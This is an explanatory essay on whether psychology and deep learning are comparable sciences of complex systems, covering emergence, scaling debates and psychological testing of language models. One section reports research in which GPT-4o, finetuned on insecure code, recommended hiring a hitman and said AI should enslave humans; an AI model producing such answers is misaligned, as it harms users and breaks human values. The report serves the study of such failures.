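# Psychology and deep learning as sciences of complex systems: how far the comparison holds

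## What is being compared, and who proposed the comparison?

Psychology is the scientific study of mind and behaviour. Machine learning is the branch of computing that builds systems which learn from data, and deep learning is the part of it that uses neural networks with many layers. The best-known products of deep learning are large language models, networks trained to predict the next piece of text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Samuel Bell and Onno Kampman, researchers at the University of Cambridge, compared psychology with machine learning in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021). They argued that human minds and deep neural networks are both complex systems with surprising emergent behaviour, so people who work on networks can learn from psychologists, including from their mistakes. They added that the comparison is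 limited because machine learning is "fundamentally an applied discipline".

### How each kind of researcher works

An experimental psychologist usually starts from a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. A test or task stands in for the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. The psychologist then recruits a sample of people, puts them in different conditions and compares what they do. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), a study of how researchers in both fields go wrong, describes the main goal as describing the causes of human behaviour. One of its examples of a typical finding is that thinking about old age makes people act older.

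To test a claim like that, a researcher might ask half the participants to think about old age and the other half to think about something neutral, and then measure how they behave. The researcher then fits a simple statistical model, often a linear regression with a handful of terms, and looks at the coefficient for the old-age condition. The usual threshold is a p-value below 0.05, which means that if thinking about old age had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty. The theory behind the experiment often predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

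A deep learning researcher starts with a task, such as labelling photographs or translating between languages, and picks an architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The largest networks have many billions of weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and training lowers this loss by gradient descent. For every weight w, the computer works out how the loss L would change if w increased slightly, then moves w a little in the direction that lowers L. The new weight is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size that the researcher chooses. The computer repeats this many times. Nobody picks the final weights by hand, which is a large part of why a network can surprise the people who built it.

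Researchers then test the network on examples they held back from training. They rank models on benchmarks, each of which combines a fixed task, dataset and scoring method. The typical paper reports that a new model beats the previous best.

Hullman and colleagues describe research in psychology and machine learning with a single outline. Researchers form a hypothesis, collect data, choose a family of possible functions and search it for the function that fits best. Psychologists then examine the fitted function's coefficients for evidence about causes, while machine learning researchers mostly look at its score on unseen data. Psychologists use the function as a tool for studying people, whereas in deep learning the function is the trained network, which is often what researchers want to understand. Bell and Kampman compare trained networks with minds, not with psychologists' regressions.

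### The 2021 paper and its occasion

Psychology's reproducibility crisis prompted the comparison. In the early 2010s critics showed how easily a motivated researcher could produce a false positive, and many published findings failed when other people repeated the experiments. Psychologists then radically reformed how they plan and report studies. The replication problem extends well beyond psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The share that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%.

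By 2021 similar doubts had arisen in machine learning, where outsiders often could not reproduce a result because they lacked the original settings or computing power. Bell and Kampman posted their paper that April. In May they presented it as a talk titled *Ideas for machine learning from psychology's reproducibility crisis* at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences.

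The setting helps to explain the remark about an applied discipline. The organisers of the workshop, ICLR's *Science and Engineering of Deep Learning* (2021), had invited people to discuss where science stops and engineering starts, and wrote that such boundaries "appear harder and harder to draw". So Bell and Kampman were speaking to an audience that had not settled whether it was doing science or engineering. In their abstract for the talk, they wrote that psychology's experience is useful whether "we seek to build machine learning systems or to understand them".

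### The argument, step by step

This is a short workshop paper with very little about the likeness between minds and networks. The full reasoning seems to be as follows.

1. A human mind and a deep neural network are both complex systems: they have many interacting parts, and their overall behaviour is hard to derive from knowledge of those parts.
2. Both show emergent behaviour, in the sense that the whole does things which nobody expected from the parts.
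3. Nobody can yet derive the behaviour of such a system from its parts, so researchers have to study it by experimenting on the whole.
4. Methods that researchers developed for one of these systems can therefore serve for the other.

The argument's main difficulty is the step from complexity to psychology, because complexity is a very broad category. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) gave a rough definition of a complex system that people still use, a system of many parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". His examples of complex systems with a layered structure included business firms, living cells and galaxies. Some of these, such as galaxies, can't be studied with psychological tests. If minds and networks have to be studied by experiment because they are complex, then networks need experiments of some kind, but a biologist could offer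 some just as well as a psychologist. To support using psychology in particular, the argument must also assume that networks share whatever feature of minds makes psychologists' methods work. Simon himself warned that an analogy between complex systems is only as good as the similarity behind it, which may be significant or superficial.

The word "yet" matters too. Simon used "complex" in a practical sense, to mean that working out the whole from the parts "is not a trivial matter". Whether that is true depends on what people can currently do, so it could stop being true of networks while remaining true of minds.

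The word "methods" is also ambiguous. Some of psychologists' methods probe a mind, such as a memory task or an intelligence test. Others keep the researcher honest, such as publishing the analysis plan before collecting any data. The argument from complexity mainly supports borrowing the first kind. Bell and Kampman's practical advice is mainly about the second, since they take it from psychology's reforms, and it would be worth considering even if minds and networks had nothing in common. Medical research had a replication crisis too, and the same remedies could be recommended there without showing that drugs resemble minds. The likeness between minds and networks does give the advice some support, because a researcher studying a system that nobody can analyse on paper has many choices and few checks, but the advice depends on it less than it first appears to.

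More recent writers have used the likeness to argue for applying psychologists' methods to AI. *From Minds to Models* (2026) argues that because the mind and AI systems are both complex, non-linear and hard to decipher, there is room to adapt cognitive modelling and psychometric testing to AI systems. The paper also mentions a different link, that AI systems carry a "fingerprint" of human psychology from their training data. This may be the better reason for using psychologists' tests on a language model, but it is much narrower, since it applies only to systems trained on records of human behaviour and not, for example, to a network trained on weather measurements.

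### The limit, and three meanings of "comparable"

Bell and Kampman's reservation is that the two fields may have different aims. Psychologists want to explain the mind. If machine learning is an applied discipline, its researchers want things that work, and a method that suits one aim can be a poor fit for the other. For example, if a change to the training procedure improves translations and no one knows why, an engineer can ship it anyway, but a researcher trying to explain how networks translate still has to find out why it helped.

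*On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. Researchers in AI and in cognitive behavioural science both build artificial agents, but AI researchers mainly want an agent that outperforms earlier ones and, in commercial settings, can become a product. In cognitive behavioural science, the agent is a hypothesis about how people think, so it matters more that the agent is psychologically plausible and interpretable. The same software could serve either purpose, which suggests that the difference lies in what people want from the agent rather than in the agent itself.

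Someone who calls psychology and machine learning comparable could mean that the two fields study the same kind of object, that they have the same kind of aim, or that their researchers make the same kind of error. One of these can be true without the others. A brewer and a microbiologist both work with yeast but want different things from it. A geologist and a psychologist both want explanations, though they study very different things. Researchers can also make the same errors when both their objects and their aims differ. Hullman and colleagues distinguish social psychology's goal of causal explanation from machine learning's goal of accurate prediction, but still find researchers in both fields who choose how to transform their data after seeing the results and leave it unclear which population their claims are about.

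Bell and Kampman claim that psychology and deep learning study similar objects. Their reservation is about the fields' aims, and most of their advice is about errors. This makes their position harder to refute than it looks, but also less unified. If machine learning turned out not to be an applied discipline, their reservation would no longer hold, but their advice would be unaffected. Proof that networks are nothing like minds would weaken the case for giving them psychological tests, but would barely affect the case for publishing analysis plans in advance.

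### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that computing has objects that must be studied by experiment is much older than deep learning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked on both artificial intelligence and human problem solving, made it the theme of their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They called the programmed machine "the organism we study" and every new program an experiment. They also complained that society tends to assume people build programs only for their economic use, whereas basic scientists build them to discover new phenomena.

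Yet Newell and Simon did not conclude that computer scientists should work like experimental psychologists. Programs are not black boxes, they said, and "we can open them up and look inside". A researcher can learn from a few runs and a look at the code that a theorem-proving program has failed to keep the number of possibilities it must search under control, without building a hundred copies and running statistics on them. That was a fair description of programs people wrote line by line, but it fits a trained network less well, because a researcher can print out the weights and still not understand how the network works.

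Simon went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969, last revised in 1996). He wrote that artificial things are things people make and describe in terms of goals, so it is natural to discuss how they ought to be, as engineers do. But a scientist can study a goal-seeking artefact as a phenomenon without adopting its goal, and can study computers "as we would rabbits or chipmunks". Simon's example was time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once. Theory gave its designers little guidance and most of their predictions about performance were badly wrong, so they built the systems, observed them and changed them. This is close to the third step of the argument above, and the project was plainly applied, so an applied aim is evidently compatible with an empirical method.

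Simon had a more specific reason than complexity for grouping computers with minds. He held that both are "symbol systems", which store, copy and change symbols, and that their behaviour depends far more on how their parts are organised than on what they are made of. He mostly wanted to carry lessons in the opposite direction from Bell and Kampman, using computers to test ideas about human thinking. The machines he had in mind did basically one thing at a time, unlike a deep network, so his reasons don't automatically support Bell and Kampman's comparison.

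The closest forerunner within machine learning is Pat Langley's 1988 editorial, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*. Langley wrote that most learning algorithms are "too complex for formal analysis", and that experiments are the natural alternative when there is no theory. He then listed the advantages machine learning researchers have over psychologists. They can vary "nature" by swapping one learning method for another, and "nurture" by changing the data. They can also remove a component and observe the effect, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. He thought this degree of control made the field more like physics and chemistry than sociology, and that researchers would only occasionally need repeated runs or significance tests.

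Langley started from much the same point as Bell and Kampman but recommended nearly the opposite of psychology's statistical habits. Almost two decades later, Chris Drummond revisited the editorial in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* and found that researchers had kept the performance tests and ignored most of the other advice. They had also adopted significance tests, while critics in psychology were attacking them. Drummond wrote that researchers almost never used the fine control that programs allow, and that they would tune their own algorithm carefully but leave its rival on default settings.

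The psychologist Denny Borsboom linked the complexity of neural networks to the use of psychologists' own experiments in *Neural networks*, a column published in the Amsterdam magazine Spiegeloog in December 2019, sixteen months before Bell and Kampman's paper. He wrote that scientists had developed neural networks to understand how brains learn, but now that the networks worked, nobody understood the networks themselves. At a symposium on deep learning, he had heard researchers describe how they addressed this problem by testing networks with the same experiments that psychologists had designed to study how people perceive and learn. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) later named this practice and defended it more fully in *Machine Psychology*, where they proposed it for large language models.

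## Are minds and deep networks both complex systems with emergent behaviour?

Bell and Kampman devote a single sentence to the similarity between minds and networks. They don't define "complex" or "emergent", and whether their claim is true depends largely on the definitions. Minds and networks both clearly fit loose definitions, but so do oceans. The claim holds for minds even under the strictest definition, but it remains unproven for most of what networks do.

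*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) uses a loose definition from the physicist Mark Newman, in which a complex system has many interacting parts whose collective behaviour is "more than the sum of their individual behaviors". The ocean qualifies, because waves are hard to predict from the properties of a water molecule. A deep network qualifies too. Each unit does simple arithmetic on its inputs, so a researcher can calculate exactly what any one unit will do. But nobody can look over billions of these calculations and see that the model will copy an unfamiliar name from an article into its summary.

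It is less clear what the parts of a mind are. Neurons are parts of a brain, but psychologists who divide the mind into memory, attention and so on are already describing what the whole does. So a network corresponds more closely to a brain, and its behaviour to a mind. Even neurons and network units match only roughly. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that biological neurons, unlike the units of a deep network, are often rhythmically active on their own. Still, brains and deep networks are both complex systems in Newman's sense.

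### What counts as emergence

The usual starting point is "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, quote its central claim that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Anderson arranged the sciences in layers, from physics at the bottom through chemistry, biology and psychology to the social sciences. Even with complete knowledge of the particles, understanding the higher layers takes new research. Minds meet this standard almost by definition, since psychology is one of Anderson's layers. Networks plausibly meet it too, because researchers need words such as "copying" to describe them, and these words don't apply to a single unit. But Anderson's claim is very general and doesn't provide a way to check doubtful cases.

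Philosophers have a more exact notion, weak emergence. Mark Bedau proposed in 1997 that a property of a whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but nobody can derive it without simulating the system step by step. A typical example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours' states. Havlík suggests that networks are similar, since we can find out what a network will be able to do only by training it. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can alter the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh.

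That is good evidence that there is no easy shortcut, but it doesn't show that there can't be one. Researchers already have a shortcut of sorts for one property of the whole, since they can often predict a large model's average loss by extending the trend from smaller models. Nobody can record the state of every neuron in a person's brain, let alone simulate what it does next, so although it is reasonable to think that minds are weakly emergent, no one has checked.

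Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set the strictest standard. For them a system is emergent when it has reorganised in such a way that a new and simpler description is enough to predict it. Engineers can predict how a liquid will flow from its mass, pressure and a few other bulk quantities. Once they know those, the positions of the individual molecules add nothing they need, so the simple description "screens off" the detailed one. Neither surprise nor a sudden change is necessary. The authors list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

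1. Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly at some point, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms condensed internal representations and uses them.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
5. Generalisation: what the system acquires on one task works on different ones.

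Human minds are a good example of emergent behaviour, because we can often predict quite well what people will do from their beliefs and desires, without mentioning neurons. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned associations between symbols that depended on a hidden context. Through trial and error, both developed a particular pattern of activity across neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. People could also acquire the pattern within minutes if someone explained the task to them. In that case, the psychological fact that the person understood the explanation accounts for the change in their neurons.

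The evidence for networks is patchier. The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression. But another study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. In September 2025, they concluded that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence, the ability to solve many problems with a few compact ideas, is unproven. The greater abilities of newer models don't settle the matter by themselves, because Krakauer and colleagues judge emergent intelligence by how a system solves problems.

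Training also makes it harder to tell whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, as in crystals. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system draws its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. If a model has absorbed an ability piece by piece from an enormous body of text, "trained" may describe the ability better than "emergent". Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which word fits. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and report that most of the 137 supposedly emergent abilities on one well-known list have not been tested against it.

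### Behaviours that researchers discover

Holtzman and colleagues use "emergent" more loosely, for behaviour that is hard to predict from the dynamics of the parts. They mainly argue that researchers now discover the behaviour of language models more often than they design it. Their running example is copying. In 2017, researchers added a special mechanism to a summarising system so that it would reproduce names from the source text. The designers of the Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, wanted it to train efficiently on parallel hardware, and language models that use it turned out to copy anyway. Engineers have also built several architectures to exploit very long texts, but these often make little use of the distant parts.

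To show what this means for research, Holtzman and colleagues ask how anyone should study an imagined model called the Newformer. A company releases it tomorrow, with an architecture nothing like a Transformer's, and it beats every existing Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. Training it cost so much that no lab, including the one that made it, can afford to do it again, and smaller versions don't behave in the same interesting ways.

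Methods that depend on the internal layout of Transformers would probably be useless for studying the Newformer. Similarly, researchers had developed ways to visualise the "gates" that control memory in recurrent networks, an older design, but these methods did not apply to the Transformers that replaced those networks. Benchmarks would show that the Newformer was better without showing how. Researchers could still study its behaviour, for example whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does, whether it needs fewer worked examples than a Transformer to pick up a task, and whether it tends to copy when it paraphrases.

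The thought experiment is somewhat biased towards studying behaviour, since it rules out every alternative. In practice, researchers have combined the study of behaviour with the study of mechanisms. They noticed that Transformers copy text, looked for the parts responsible, and found some that also continue more abstract patterns. Holtzman and colleagues think this is the right order, with researchers first finding out what a model does and then looking for the mechanism.

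They also define a behaviour precisely. Let M be the model, X a prompt drawn at random from some collection, and R the random numbers that the model uses in choosing its words, so that M(X, R) is the output. A behaviour B is a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the prompt alone. It explains the model to the extent that it carries information about the output:

I(M(X, R); B(X)) = H(M(X, R)) − H(M(X, R) | B(X))

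H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the output, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is the uncertainty before applying the rule, and the second is what remains afterwards.

Suppose a model receives half its prompts in English and half in French. It replies "yes" or "no" to English and "oui" or "non" to French, and all four replies are equally common. Without a rule, there are four equally likely replies, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The rule "the reply is in the language of the prompt" leaves two possible replies for any given prompt, or 1 bit, so the rule carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information. The rule "the reply is a single word" is always right, but it carries no information because it excludes none of the four replies.

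A rule can score highly without explaining anything. If the model uses no randomness, the most informative rule is a complete copy of the model. Holtzman and colleagues therefore add a penalty for length, and look for rules that shorten the description of the outputs by more than the length of the rule itself. The score also depends on the collection of prompts, so a rule that scores well on ordinary questions may score poorly on gibberish.

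A psychologist could use this definition unchanged, because nothing in it is specific to networks. M could be a person answering a questionnaire, but it could also be a thermostat. The definition therefore lets us describe minds and networks in the same terms, but it doesn't show that they are alike.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

For several years the most prominent evidence of emergence in networks came from making them bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. The paper traced the idea to Anderson, but it compared large models with small ones, whereas Anderson had compared wholes with their parts.

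Their examples come from models that have long been superseded. On a test of short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, with one example given, even the largest GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance, so GPT-3 seems to have failed because it was too small.

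Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. In their mathematical model the loss for each token, or piece of text, falls smoothly as the number of parameters grows. The probability p of getting one token right is e raised to the power of minus the loss, so it rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only for an exact match. If an answer has L tokens, the chance of getting all of them right is roughly p to the power of L. (It is only roughly so because errors on different tokens aren't really independent.) For an answer ten tokens long, the figures are:

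| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The left-hand column goes up in equal steps while the number of errors goes down in equal steps. Someone who sees only the right-hand column would think that little changed for two steps and that the model then learned the task.

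Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring exact answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used many more test questions, the small models turned out to score slightly above chance, by too little for a short test to detect. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave full marks or none on multiple-choice questions.

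Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could make small improvements look like emergence, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared on classification tasks. Berti and colleagues object that the replacement measure can make a large error look small. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair if the question is whether a model can add, but it matters less for judging whether the model was getting closer to doing so.

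Later experiments found some thresholds that gentler scoring doesn't remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and compared their loss during training with their results on twelve tests. On eight of the tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the exam questions by the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results are better evidence that improvement starts there than that performance jumps. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

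*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that partly supports both sides. Researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small networks on an addition task, and networks of the same size differed only in the seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than those in training and one that had not. The share of successful runs increased smoothly with network size. A researcher who trained one network per size could get a failure at one size and a success at the next, which would look like a sudden leap.

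They found the same thing in a more realistic setting. They reset the last layer of a half-billion-parameter language model to random values and retrained the model 80 times on a mixture that was 10% exam questions. Some of the retrained models scored near zero because they never picked up the multiple-choice format, while the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure. A model three times as large scored at least 25% every time. So an individual model can make a real jump even though the odds of success change gradually.

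This may also explain an apparent conflict with a study by Sun and Wang (2025), which Berti and colleagues describe. The study covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any. Combining thousands of models with different designs and training could easily average out the jumps that individual models make. The dispute continues, and a textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents both sides.

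Schaeffer's paper shows that many abilities improve gradually from one model to the next, which makes them less surprising, but this matters less for the comparison with minds than one might expect. The paper doesn't show that anyone can derive those abilities from the weights, and a model can develop a new internal organisation while its performance improves smoothly. It therefore doesn't establish Schaeffer's broader claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Krakauer and colleagues make the converse point that performance can improve suddenly without any new internal organisation. For example, nobody would call it emergence when a computer program does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then works perfectly.

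### A surprise that does not depend on scoring

A different kind of result better supports the word "surprising" in Bell and Kampman's sentence. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the effects of finetuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended the work in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*.

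The finetuning data consisted of 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and no comment or warning. As expected, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes recommended hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband, or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers (ones at odds with human values) 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

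Three comparisons narrow down the cause. The change didn't appear in models finetuned on secure code, in models finetuned to comply with harmful requests, or in models finetuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore wasn't enough to produce the effect. The authors hypothesise that the apparent intent behind the code matters, and that training on code that looks malicious makes a model behave more maliciously in general.

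Scoring does not explain the surprise here, which was that training on one narrow task changed answers about marriage and boredom. That surprise did not depend on how steep a curve was, and no choice of scale makes it predictable. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for its agreement with human values, and answers below a cut-off of 30 counted as misaligned. But the researchers also used a continuous measure on an open model from Alibaba, the probability of choosing a harmful answer over a harmless one. This probability kept rising throughout training on insecure code, but levelled off or fell with secure code.

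There is little record of what researchers expected. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports in its supplement that, to the authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behaviour, and that machine learning researchers generally found it surprising. An absence of predictions is weaker evidence than failed predictions, but it is enough to support the modest claim that networks do things their makers don't foresee.

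It is an open question whether the effect is emergent in the stricter sense. The supplement defends the name on the grounds that the effect grows with model size, as in Wei and colleagues' definition, but acknowledges that Krakauer and colleagues consider that usage too broad. To meet their standard, someone would have to find a simple internal variable that produces the bad answers and makes the details of the weights irrelevant. The hypothesis about intent, a psychological description of the kind people use for each other, is a candidate for such a simple account. It fits the otherwise puzzling fact that identical code has a different effect when the user has asked for it.

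### What else networks would have to share with minds

Emergence in the looser senses is no better a reason than complexity for studying networks with psychologists' methods, because the weather shows it too. Havlík compares networks' sensitivity to their starting weights with Edward Lorenz's discovery that rounding the numbers in a weather model could ruin a forecast. Economies are also complex, and economists use unemployment figures and interest rates instead of following every worker.

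Krakauer and colleagues' "knowledge-in" category covers systems that adapt to an environment and store what they have learned, which excludes the weather. But it includes economies and whole organisms as well as brains, so studying a network that learns could require economics or biology rather than psychology.

Goals narrow the comparison further. Psychologists often explain an action by what a person wants and believes, which works only if the person acts fairly consistently on those wants and beliefs. Simon's argument that scientists can study goal-seeking artefacts as natural phenomena gives some support for explaining networks this way. Bell and Kampman suggest at the end of their paper that psychology can supply "top-down" theories, which start from what a system does and divide it into functions. They seem to assume, without arguing for it, that a network's behaviour divides up as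 a person's does. In the case of emergent misalignment, an explanation in terms of intent fits the control experiments, but Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour itself as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

Language is perhaps the strongest reason to expect that questions designed for people will get informative answers from a language model. Holtzman and colleagues come close to making this case, although they were arguing for a science of complex systems and not for psychology in particular. They write that as long as developers train models to imitate things people understand, the models will show patterns people can recognise. People are also very good at noticing when human language is slightly off, which is why most of the behaviours researchers have named are failures, such as getting stuck in a loop. *From Minds to Models* adds that the training data contain a "fingerprint"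 of human psychology.

They are not reasons to think that the answers come about in the same way. Holtzman and colleagues say they don't expect models to learn language as humans do, and Krakauer and colleagues think that people rely on compact ideas, while models may rely on a vast number of special cases. The argument from language also doesn't apply to deep networks that work on other things, such as the shapes of proteins.

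## What do psychologists' methods show when they are used on networks?

Researchers have used psychologists' methods of experimental design to predict specific mistakes that language models make, including some that nobody would guess from the models' exam results. Hagendorff and colleagues call this kind of work machine psychology, which they define as the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, without directly inspecting its inner workings. This lets university researchers study commercial models whose weights are secret.

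The 2024 version of the review contrasts machine psychology with benchmarking. Developers use benchmarks to compare and improve models, while machine psychologists want to know what representation or procedure underlies a behaviour. Each of their experiments therefore starts from a hypothesis about how a model with a certain ability should behave differently from one without it. The experiment also needs controls to rule out other reasons for a success. Failures are hard to interpret too. People who know how to add still get sums wrong, so psychologists distinguish competence (the underlying ability) from performance (what someone does on a particular occasion).

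### Effects, capacities and levels

A law of physics can explain the events that fall under it. In *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that psychology's laws are mostly "effects", regularities that themselves need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, someone who is played the sound "ba" while watching lips form "ga" tends to hear "da", and knowing about the effect doesn't tell us why this happens.

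For Cummins, the main things to explain are capacities, such as the capacity to understand speech. Psychologists explain a capacity by breaking it into simpler ones and showing how these work together, which he called functional analysis. Effects are still useful as clues. Suppose two machines multiply, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. They give the same answers, but we can tell from their timing which procedure each uses, because the first takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while the second takes about the same time for both.

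Bell and Kampman recommend "top-down" theories of this kind for networks. Researchers would keep dividing a network's abilities until the pieces were simple enough to look for inside the network, and a list of effects would not identify such pieces.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) groups the available tools by the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for studying any information-processing system.

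| Level | Question | Example of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Derive likely errors from the training objective |
| Algorithmic | What procedure and representations does it use? | Study its pattern of errors as a task changes |
| Implementation | How do the physical parts carry out the procedure? | Copy internal activity from one run into another and see whether the answer changes |

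Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we understand a network's hardware, its sequence of matrix multiplications and its training objective. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure that the trained weights carry out, and the software specifies the multiplications but not that procedure.

### Predicting errors from the training objective

The most developed example is at the computational level. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked what problem the models had been trained to solve. Biologists often reason this way about animals. Clark's nutcracker stores thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which depends much less on stored food. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text.

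Suppose that someone gives a model a coded message to decipher. The model has to find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the probability of this coded message if the output were the correct decoding. The second is how common the output is in text, whatever the input. Only one decoding of a simple cipher is correct, so the first factor should be zero for every other output, and the second shouldn't matter. But networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, and when several outputs remain possible, the more common ones have an advantage.

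For example, one of the test sentences was "Well, if they don't code, so be it". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model treats the coded text as 19 times more likely if the original word was "code" than if it was "come", but that "come" is 100 times more common in such a sentence. Then "come" ends up about five times more probable than "code", and the model gets the sentence wrong. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave much as if they did this calculation, not that they do it.

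"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer was common text and when the task was common. It predicted a smaller effect from how common the input was. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded, on eleven tasks.

In the cipher task, the model had to move every letter 13 places back in the alphabet. The researchers made very improbable text by replacing some words in ordinary sentences from a news site with unlikely ones, then shuffling the result. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones, although the procedure is the same for both. In a letter-counting task, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues, who report these two figures, think this is because "30" appears more often in text. For lists of up to 100 items, GPT-4's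 accuracy correlated more closely with how common the number was than with how large it was.

Several comparisons make other explanations less likely. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. But GPT-4 was only 21% accurate when it had to encode ordinary sentences, which meant producing gibberish. It sorted words correctly 80% of the time into alphabetical order but 32% of the time into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. When it sorted numbers, for which ascending and descending order are both common, it scored 82% and 80% respectively.

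McCoy and colleagues also predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an unlikely word of similar spelling, and both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. For instance, GPT-4 changed "of their owl" to "of their own". With a rarer cipher that moved letters ten places, it sometimes answered with a famous quotation unrelated to the message, such as the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

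Nobody would have made these predictions from benchmark scores. A score for counting is an average, so it doesn't show that the model is reliable at 30 and unreliable at 29. The theory also helped the researchers choose what to test, which matters because a language model can attempt almost any task and nobody can test them all.

This is good evidence for borrowing psychologists' way of reasoning, but weaker evidence that networks are like people. The predictions were based on how the models were trained, and a person who could decode one of these messages could presumably decode the others about as well. McCoy and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system instead of evaluating them as if they were human.

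### The same tests on newer models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it the cipher test in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 but, like GPT-4, was more accurate on probable sentences.

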